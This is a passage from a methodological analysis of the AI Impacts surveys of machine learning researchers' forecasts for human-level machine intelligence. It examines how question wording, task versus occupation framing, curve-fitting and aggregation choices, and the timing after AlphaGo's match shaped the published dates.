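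That estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of 0.044 and a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 49% sooner. Later surveys give stronger evidence. For 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.570, which means 43% sooner. They write 57%, apparently because they read the coefficient as a percentage. In 2023, forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years with one wording and 34 with the other.

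The effect of wording varies a lot between items. For each item, the table below shows one group's median number of years until a 50% chance, and the median probability that the other group gave for the same date. If wording had no effect, every figure in the last column would be about 50%.

| Event | Years to an even chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance by then (fixed years) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 | 30% |
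| AI researcher fully automatable | 50 | 10% |
| Truck driver fully automatable | 10 | 50% |
| Proving publishable theorems | 50 | 40% |
| Composing a Top 40 song | 10 | 28% |
| Reading aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 50% |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 10 | 58% |
| Transcribing accented speech in noise | 10 | 70% |

Grace and colleagues report that wording affected the answers to all their forecasting questions. Grace says, a little more cautiously, that the fixed-years wording gave later forecasts for most of the tasks and occupations. The medians for the 20 milestones fit the more cautious claim better. The fixed-years wording gave a later date for a 50% chance in ten cases, the same date in three and an earlier date in two, and the other five medians are too coarse to tell. So few people answered each version of a milestone question that the exceptions could easily be due to chance.

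The team had seen the pattern before it invited any researchers. Grace mentions that Mechanical Turk workers who tried the questions also gave later forecasts with the fixed-years wording on most questions. The results are unpublished, so it isn't clear how many workers took part or how large the gap was. But the trials suggest that the effect isn't limited to machine learning researchers. They may also explain why the team used both wordings, even though this halved the number of answers to each version.

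Nobody has established why the wording matters. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities wording implies that the event will reach a 90% chance at some point. A skeptic has to enter a huge number of years or write "never", but could enter 0% if given the fixed-years wording. The years listed in the fixed-years wording (10, 20 and 40) might also influence people by making the question seem to be about the near future. The experiment can't test this, because everyone with that wording saw the same years.

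### Tasks or occupations?

The second split, between HLMI and full automation of labor, produced a much bigger gap. With the fixed-probabilities wording, the median time until an even chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation. With the fixed-years wording, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

This looks like a contradiction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so HLMI should not come before full automation. Grace and colleagues write in their preprint on the 2023 survey that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, but it is hard to see how that relationship could explain a gap of half a century.

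Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts, which appeared in three surveys. In 2016, the aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 and of full automation by 2138. The same questions produced dates of 2060 and 2164 in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023, when 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the full automation question. The software assigned the questions at random, so some difference between the two versions must have caused the gap.

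The experiment can't identify what that was, because the versions differ in several ways at once. AI Impacts' printout of the questionnaire shows these differences:

| | HLMI version | Occupations version |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Forecasts requested just before | None | Four named occupations, then one that the respondent expects to be among the last |
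| Proviso about science | Assume no major negative disruption | None |
| Condition | HLMI "exists" | Machines "could be built" |
| Last date in the fixed-years wording | 40 years | 50 years |

In the clover example, the merchant's two letters differed by a single clause, so only that clause could have caused any gap. In the survey, each respondent got either every feature of one version or every feature of the other. We can therefore see the average effect of all the features together, but not how much each one contributed.

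Some of the differences are unlikely to matter much. Something can be buildable before it exists, so that difference should have made full automation come earlier, not later. The proviso works in the right direction, since people who expect a war or a collapse of research funding would give later dates unless told to ignore such things. But it is far too weak to explain the gap alone. Suppose a typical respondent held both median views for 20 years ahead, and thought that a major disruption would rule out automation entirely. The chance of avoiding a disruption would then have to be:

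0.01% ÷ 10% = 0.1%

Hardly anyone in 2016 can have been 99.9% sure that science would suffer a major disruption by 2036.

The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. Respondents had just named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and they put its automation at 50, 100 and 200 years for the three probabilities. Their medians for full automation were almost the same, at 50, 90 and 200 years. They seem to have more or less reused their dates for that one job. This is sensible, because labor isn't fully automated until the last job is. People asked about HLMI weren't prompted to name such a job and may never have thought about the hardest tasks. But picturing a vivid example could also have made automation seem harder than it is.

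Naming a final job can't fully explain the gap either. Respondents dated the four named occupations first, and their median for a 50% chance of automating one of them, AI researcher, was already 50 years. That is ten years later than the median for HLMI, which should include everything an AI researcher does. So much of the gap may come from thinking about occupations at all. Grace and colleagues suggest, from their experience testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". They also suggest that some respondents may have imagined companies replacing their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

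A cleaner experiment would change one feature at a time. Testing only the definition, the earlier questions and the proviso, with two settings each, would take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, or 16 with both wordings. With 16 versions, the 2016 survey would have had about 22 people for each, enough to detect only very large effects. A simpler option was to add one group that was asked the full automation question without the questions about occupations first. If that group had given dates close to those for HLMI, the earlier questions would have been the likely cause of the gap between the two sets of dates.

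### A date that respondents never gave

The third method avoids both problems because respondents never had to give a date. As in Lena's case, the team took the progress a respondent reported in one research area and projected it forward at the same speed. AI Impacts calls this an approximate "outside view" because it relies on past progress instead of a person's feeling about the future.

Small differences in the estimated fraction change the result a lot. Lena's answer of 10% over five years implied another 45 years, but 5% would have implied 95, and 20% only 20. Few people could say with confidence whether their field had covered 5% or 10% of the distance to a goal it has never reached.

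The assumption of steady progress also conflicts with the respondents' own answers, since about two thirds said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Take someone with six years' experience who says the area has covered 10% of the distance, two thirds of it in the last three years. The two calculations are:

average speed over all six years: 6 × 90 ÷ 10 = 54 more years

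speed over the last three years: 3 × 90 ÷ 6.67 ≈ 40 more years

The method as used gives 54. It also produces a date for only one research area, while HLMI would need every area to reach human-level performance. These two problems bias the dates in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether they are too late or too early as forecasts of HLMI. AI Impacts shows the results only as a graph, and the paper doesn't report them, so the method had little influence on the survey's published conclusions.

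### From three answers to one curve

To get a single forecast for HLMI, the team had to combine years from one half of the group with probabilities from the other. A few enormous answers would have distorted an average of the raw years anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that among 27 people who received the fixed-probabilities wording in 2016 and answered again in 2019, the median 2016 answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 97 years, but the mean was 11,315.

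Grace and colleagues instead converted each person's answers into a curve showing the chance of HLMI by any future year. Both wordings supply three points on such a curve. The team joined them with a gamma curve, which starts at 0% today and climbs toward 100%. Two numbers control it: the *shape*, which determines how slowly it gets going, and the *scale*, which stretches it over a longer or shorter period. When the shape is 2 and the scale is *s*, the formula is simple:

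chance within *t* years = 1 − (1 + *t* ÷ *s*) × e^(−*t* ÷ *s*)

Software uses the method of least squares to search for the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three points. It squares the vertical distance between the curve and each point, adds the three squares, and keeps the curve with the smallest total.

Suppose Omar receives the fixed-probabilities wording and answers 11, 35 and 80 years. A curve with a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 21 passes within one percentage point of all three answers. With the same shape but a scale of 30, the curve would miss them by about 5, 17 and 15 percentage points. Ines receives the fixed-years wording and gives chances of 1%, 5% and 15% within 10, 20 and 40 years. The curve that best fits her answers has a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 60.

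The team then averaged everyone's curves, year by year:

| Years from now | Omar | Ines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 4% | 15% |
| 40 | 57% | 14% | 36% |
| 57 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 50% | 72% |

The aggregate forecast for these two people is therefore a 50% chance within 57 years. Averaging the times at which each person's forecast reached 50%, 35 and about 100 years, would have given 68 years. For the real respondents, the average curve crossed 50% at 45 years. Grace later explained that the "median" dates in the paper are usually where the average curve crosses 50%, not the middle respondent's answer.

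Ines never mentioned a date beyond 40 years, so her even chance at 100 years comes from the gamma curve. Many others' dates did too. The median answer for 40 years was 30%, so at least half of the people with the fixed-years wording expected an even chance of HLMI only after the last date on their page. For full automation, the median had reached just 3% after 50 years, so the aggregate date of 122 years relies even more on extrapolation. Another limitation, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

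Averaging probabilities also gives a lot of weight to people who expect HLMI very soon. The aggregate forecast reached a 10% chance after nine years, while the median respondent expected a 10% chance after 15 years with one wording and 20 with the other. High probabilities for the first decade from only a minority of respondents would be enough to lift the average to 10%.

The team used bootstrapping to estimate how much the average curve might vary by chance. A computer drew 259 respondents at random from the 259 real ones, allowing repeats, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. It kept each person's three answers together and calculated a new average curve. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each year formed the confidence interval. The interval reflects only chance variation in who answered, not any bias from the questions.

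### Why average the two wordings?

Grace and colleagues say that earlier research offers no clear guidance on which wording gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged over both. That is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the bias. The combined forecast is too late if the fixed-probabilities wording is accurate, and too early if the fixed-years wording is. If both wordings bias answers in the same direction, averaging leaves that error in place.

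Weighting the two wordings equally is also a choice. In 2023 they produced forecasts of 17 and 34 years, and the combined forecast was 24. A team with reason to trust one wording twice as much could have published a noticeably different date from the same answers.

In its other experiment, by contrast, the team never averaged the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, although it thought the two questions were logically similar. It published the results separately, as 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. This is more informative because readers can see how much the answer depends on the question. The paper also shows separate results for the two wordings of the HLMI question, but only in a supplementary graph.

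Zhang and colleagues combined the curves differently when they reanalyzed the 2016 answers. They still fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then drew a single curve using the median shape and the median scale. They preferred this method because there was evidence that it produced more accurate forecasts, and because a few extreme answers would affect it less. For Omar and Ines, it gives a shape of 2 and a scale of about 40, and moves the even chance from 57 years to 68.

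For the real HLMI answers the change was smaller, and in the other direction:

| Chance of HLMI | Averaging the curves | Median shape and scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2058 |

So the survey's best-known date barely depends on the choice between these methods, though the early part of the forecast does. Some milestones moved much further. The date by which a machine had a 50% chance of being able to assemble any LEGO set went from late 2024 to 2035. The later date is hard to defend as a summary of what respondents thought, because with either wording at least half of them gave a 50% chance or better within ten years, or by 2026. The problem may be that a person's shape and scale only make sense together. The median shape and the median scale can come from two different people, so even a method with a good record for accuracy may produce a curve that resembles nobody's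 opinion.

### Two mistakes about years

The fixed-years versions of the occupations and milestones questions asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI version asked about 10, 20 and 40. AI Impacts attributes the 40 to a typo. The 2023 team knew about the mistake and repeated it to keep its results comparable with earlier ones. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues kept 40 years for people who had taken the 2016 survey and asked new respondents about 50.

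Because of the mistake, HLMI and full automation can't be compared exactly at the third date, but this hardly matters for the main finding. The chance of HLMI within 50 years can't be lower than the chance within 40, so the median would have been at least 30%, against 3% for full automation. The mistake was also useful, because the median date from the other wording happened to be 40 years too, so the 50% in that wording can be compared directly with the 30% in this one.

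The second mistake is in the paper, where Grace and colleagues list the years as 10, 25 and 50. The questionnaire never asked about 25 years. The team probably didn't carry this mistake into its HLMI calculations. Using 25 and 50 where respondents had seen 20 and 40 would have stretched the later part of those curves by a quarter and made the forecast too late. Zhang and Dafoe worked on both surveys, and the report on the second survey correctly gives the 2016 years for HLMI as 10, 20 and 40. Its reanalysis of the 2016 answers, though by a different method, came within three years of the original forecast.

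## Does it matter that the survey followed AlphaGo's match?

The 2016 survey opened seven weeks after AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The match could have led researchers to give earlier dates for HLMI. Nothing suggests a large effect, but a moderate one is possible, and the survey could not have measured it.

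| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July and December 2015 | ICML and NIPS take place, which settles who is eligible for the survey |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in private |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces that result and publishes its method |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul |
| 3 May 2016 | First survey answers |
| 17 May 2016 | Apparent date of the published questionnaire |
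| 28 June 2016 | Last survey answers |

The news was close to many respondents' own work. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described beating a professional as a feat that people had thought was "at least a decade away". In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), also called the win over Lee a milestone reached a decade early. Both descriptions come from the program's makers. Lee was less impressed and thought that humans could still challenge AlphaGo at its current level, according to Janjevic (2016) in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*.

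### The questionnaire of 17 May

The questionnaire that AI Impacts published is headed "16-05-17 AI Survey 12 – final". The date is 17 May 2016, two weeks after the first answers, if the year comes first, or 16 May 2017, in the month the preprint appeared, if the day does. The later date could be when someone exported the questions. The word "final" fits 2016 a little better, since a team is more likely to label a version final while it is running a survey than a year later.

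There is other evidence of a change at about that time. AI Impacts notes on its results page that a few people may have answered a slightly different version of one question "in an initial round", and that the results exclude those answers. Perhaps the team tried the survey on a few researchers from 3 May, revised it, and sent the final version to everyone else from about 17 May. Most answers would then have come between nine and fifteen weeks after the match.

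That is a guess, because AI Impacts doesn't date the initial round or describe the change. The note is attached to the question about a dramatic speedup in technology after HLMI, not to the question about when HLMI will arrive. Other questions may have changed too, but the note gives no reason to think that the one about HLMI's arrival did. Probably few answers were discarded, since the speedup question has 225 usable answers, about as many as the two questions beside it (232 and about 214).

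The revision hardly matters here because both versions went out after AlphaGo's match. Comparing them would not show what researchers thought before it.

### How the match could have changed the answers

One possibility is that researchers learned something from the match and sensibly changed their minds. Take a researcher who thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with HLMI 30 years away, or a slow path, with HLMI 60 years away. She expects to wait 45 years on average. If an early win at Go is twice as likely on the fast path, the win should raise her probability for that path from a half to two thirds:

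⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 60 = 40 years

If AlphaGo's match led a researcher to forecast an AI milestone five years sooner than she had before, she made no mistake. A survey of what researchers believed in mid-2016 should reflect what they had learned by then.

The match could also have influenced researchers' answers more than it should have. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and millions had just watched a machine beat a champion. A researcher who would have said 45 years in January might have said 30 in May and returned to 45 by the following year, without learning anything new. In that case, the survey would be a misleading guide to researchers' settled opinions.

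Finally, the match could have changed who answered. Researchers excited or worried by AlphaGo might have been keener to take a survey on AI, though the vague invitation limited this effect. The match could not have changed who was on the list, because everyone had qualified with a paper from 2015.

The questionnaire did little to remind people of AlphaGo. The only question that named it was a milestone at step 5 of 7. Everyone had already forecast either HLMI or the automation of occupations at step 1, so the milestone can't have affected those forecasts unless the software let people go back and change earlier answers.

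It could have affected the questions on AI safety at step 6, but not by much. According to Grace and colleagues, 42 people answered the Go milestone. If half of them then received the general question on safety research, they made up about 21 of its roughly 176 respondents. Even if reading about AlphaGo had raised support for safety research among those 21 by 20 percentage points, the overall figure would have risen by only:

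(21 ÷ 176) × 20 ≈ 2.4 points

The Go milestone allowed a machine only as much practice as a human gets, which also drew attention to AlphaGo's main weakness. The aggregate forecast was 17.6 years, the longest for any of the seven game-playing milestones, compared with six years for StarCraft II. So respondents were not overly optimistic about Go itself, but the question was designed to remove AlphaGo's advantage, which makes it a weak test of whether the match impressed them.

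### Why the survey can't measure the effect

To measure the effect of the match, the team would have needed forecasts from similar people who had not heard about it. They could not create such a group by random assignment, as they could when testing the wording of a question. There was no earlier round of the survey, and by May 2016 it would have been hard to find a machine learning researcher who didn't know the result.

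It could have tested part of the effect by reminding a random half of respondents about AlphaGo just before the HLMI question. That would have shown whether thinking about the match changed their answers, though not what they had already learned from it. The test would also have been imprecise. Splitting the 259 people who forecast HLMI would have produced two groups of about 130, the same sizes as in the experiment on fixed years and fixed probabilities. The standard error in that experiment was 0.168 on a logarithmic scale, so the smallest effect that would clearly stand out from chance is:

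1.96 × 0.168 ≈ 0.33, and e^−0.33 ≈ 0.72

The team could have been confident that a reminder had any effect only if it shortened forecasts by at least about 28%, or 11 years for a 40-year forecast.

The team has some unpublished evidence in the responses to the optional comment boxes. Only about 26 people who forecast HLMI would have seen the box for listing their considerations, and some must have left it blank. But if several of them mentioned AlphaGo without prompting, that would be a good sign that respondents were thinking about the match.

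Answers came seven to fifteen weeks after the match, so the team could also check whether people who responded later gave later forecasts. But late respondents may differ from early ones in other ways, and the match was probably still famous in June, as it had been in May.

### Were the dates unusually early?

In Grace's comparison, the 2016 survey's median was 2057, later than the 2035 to 2050 of earlier surveys. If AlphaGo had made researchers much more optimistic about progress, the 2016 survey should have produced earlier dates than those surveys.

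This counts against a very large effect, but the definition of HLMI had become stricter and the team had asked different people. Compared with the latest of the earlier medians, the difference is:

2057 − 2050 = 7 years = effect of the definition + effect of the people + effect of recent news

The seven-year difference could reflect the stricter definition, AlphaGo's match and other advances, and we can't separate their effects using that number alone. The stricter definition might have added seven years while the news had no effect, or it might equally have added 20 while AlphaGo and other advances took away 13.

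Calendar dates also exaggerate the change, because someone who always answers "in 40 years" will give a later date in each new survey. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll gave a median of 2050, which was about 37 years away at the time. The 2016 median was about 40 years away, so the two forecasts are close when measured in years from the survey.

Surveys after the match don't suggest a burst of optimism either. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys on the timing of HLMI, going back to 1972. Most of the aggregate dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but since 2016 most have fallen between 2040 and 2070. Here too, the definitions and respondents varied, and the dates would have moved somewhat later even if people had kept predicting the same number of years until HLMI.

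### The same people three years later

Zhang and colleagues could match the 2016 and 2019 forecasts of 49 respondents, who received the same definition and wording both times. Their date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

The forecast date moved 14 years later between 2016 and 2019, which would be expected if AlphaGo had made people too optimistic in 2016 and its influence had since faded. About three of those years could come from people giving the same number of years in 2019 as in 2016 out of habit. But the forecast wait also grew, from 46 years to 57.

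Zhang and colleagues found that the change was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation shows why. The standard error from the wording experiment implies that the 2016 forecasts had a standard deviation of about 1.35 on the logarithmic scale, so many people gave a wait several times longer or shorter than the typical one. If each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.5, the changes between them would vary by about the same amount. For 49 people:

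standard error: 1.35 ÷ √49 ≈ 0.19

observed change: ln(57 ÷ 46) ≈ 0.21

The observed change is only slightly larger than one standard error. It would need to be about two standard errors to be hard to attribute to chance, which means the panel's date would have had to move to about 2086 instead of 2076. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but at any plausible correlation the panel could have detected only a very large shift.

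The results also depended on the wording. In separate tests of the raw answers, the change had a p-value of 0.03 among people given the fixed-years wording and 0.86 among those given the fixed-probabilities wording. The first would be significant on its own, but it narrowly misses the threshold of 0.025 that allows for two tests. If researchers had really become less optimistic, both groups should have shown some sign of it.

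The low response rate creates a further problem. Only 24% of the 2016 respondents replied, and the 49 matched forecasts come from 19% of the 259 people who had forecast HLMI. Because the comparison uses the same people both times, a change in who answered can't explain the move from 2062 to 2076. But the 49 may have changed their minds more, or less, than everyone else did. If nobody else's forecast had moved, the average shift among all 259 would have been only about:

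(49 ÷ 259) × 14 ≈ 2.6 years

The panel may have been unusual from the start. Its combined 2016 forecast for HLMI was 2062, compared with 2058 for all the 2016 respondents when Zhang and colleagues combined the forecasts in the same way. That fits with the panel's shortage of people who had studied in Asia, since that group tended to expect HLMI sooner. The four-year difference shows that the 49 panel members did not perfectly represent the original group, but it doesn't mean that their forecasts changed differently over time.

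The 2019 survey also followed exciting news. In July, two months before it opened, researchers from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University reported that their program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker. Pluribus got less attention than AlphaGo, but any survey of a fast-moving field is likely to follow some exciting news.

The new people surveyed in 2019 gave an aggregate date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents. This looks more stable than the panel's answers, but the new group's definition of HLMI was easier to meet, so they should have given an earlier date if opinions hadn't changed.

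AI Impacts put the same questions to earlier respondents again in 2022, so a longer panel may exist. Their answers could show whether the forecasts they made just after the match look unusual beside the ones they made six years later, but AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey doesn't report them.

### What later surveys add

The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept the 2016 definition and most of the 2016 questions, so they give a better picture of how opinion has moved:

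| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in which people answered | May–June | June–August | October |
| 50% chance of HLMI (aggregate) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance of a dramatic technological speedup within two years of HLMI (median) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome (mean) | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share wanting higher priority for AI safety research | 48% | 69% | 70% |

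If excitement about AlphaGo had temporarily pulled the 2016 survey's forecast date forward by a decade, the date should have moved later once the excitement faded. Instead, it was a year earlier by 2022. This is some evidence that the 2016 forecast was not just a temporary reaction to the match, but real progress over those six years could also have brought the date forward and hidden the effect of fading excitement.

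The 2023 result is less reassuring. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March. In the October 2023 survey, the forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in 2022, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. Researchers' forecasts can evidently change quickly when progress is conspicuous. They could have changed just as quickly in early 2016, but there is no way to tell because nobody had asked these questions before.

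No one can say how much of the 13-year change ChatGPT caused. Grace and colleagues list several other events of that year, including rival chatbots, two widely publicized open letters on AI safety and the first government moves toward regulation. Expanding the survey from two venues to six probably explains little of the change.

The other answers suggest that excitement alone did not drive the responses. The 32 milestones common to both surveys moved earlier by an average of only one year between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later. The median chance of a speedup after HLMI stayed at 20%. Support for safety research rose by 21 points between 2016 and 2022, when the date for HLMI barely changed, but stayed almost flat between 2022 and 2023, when the date changed sharply. A general mood about AI would probably have moved these answers together. If researchers reacted to AlphaGo in a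 similar way, the match may have changed their dates for HLMI without changing many of their other answers.
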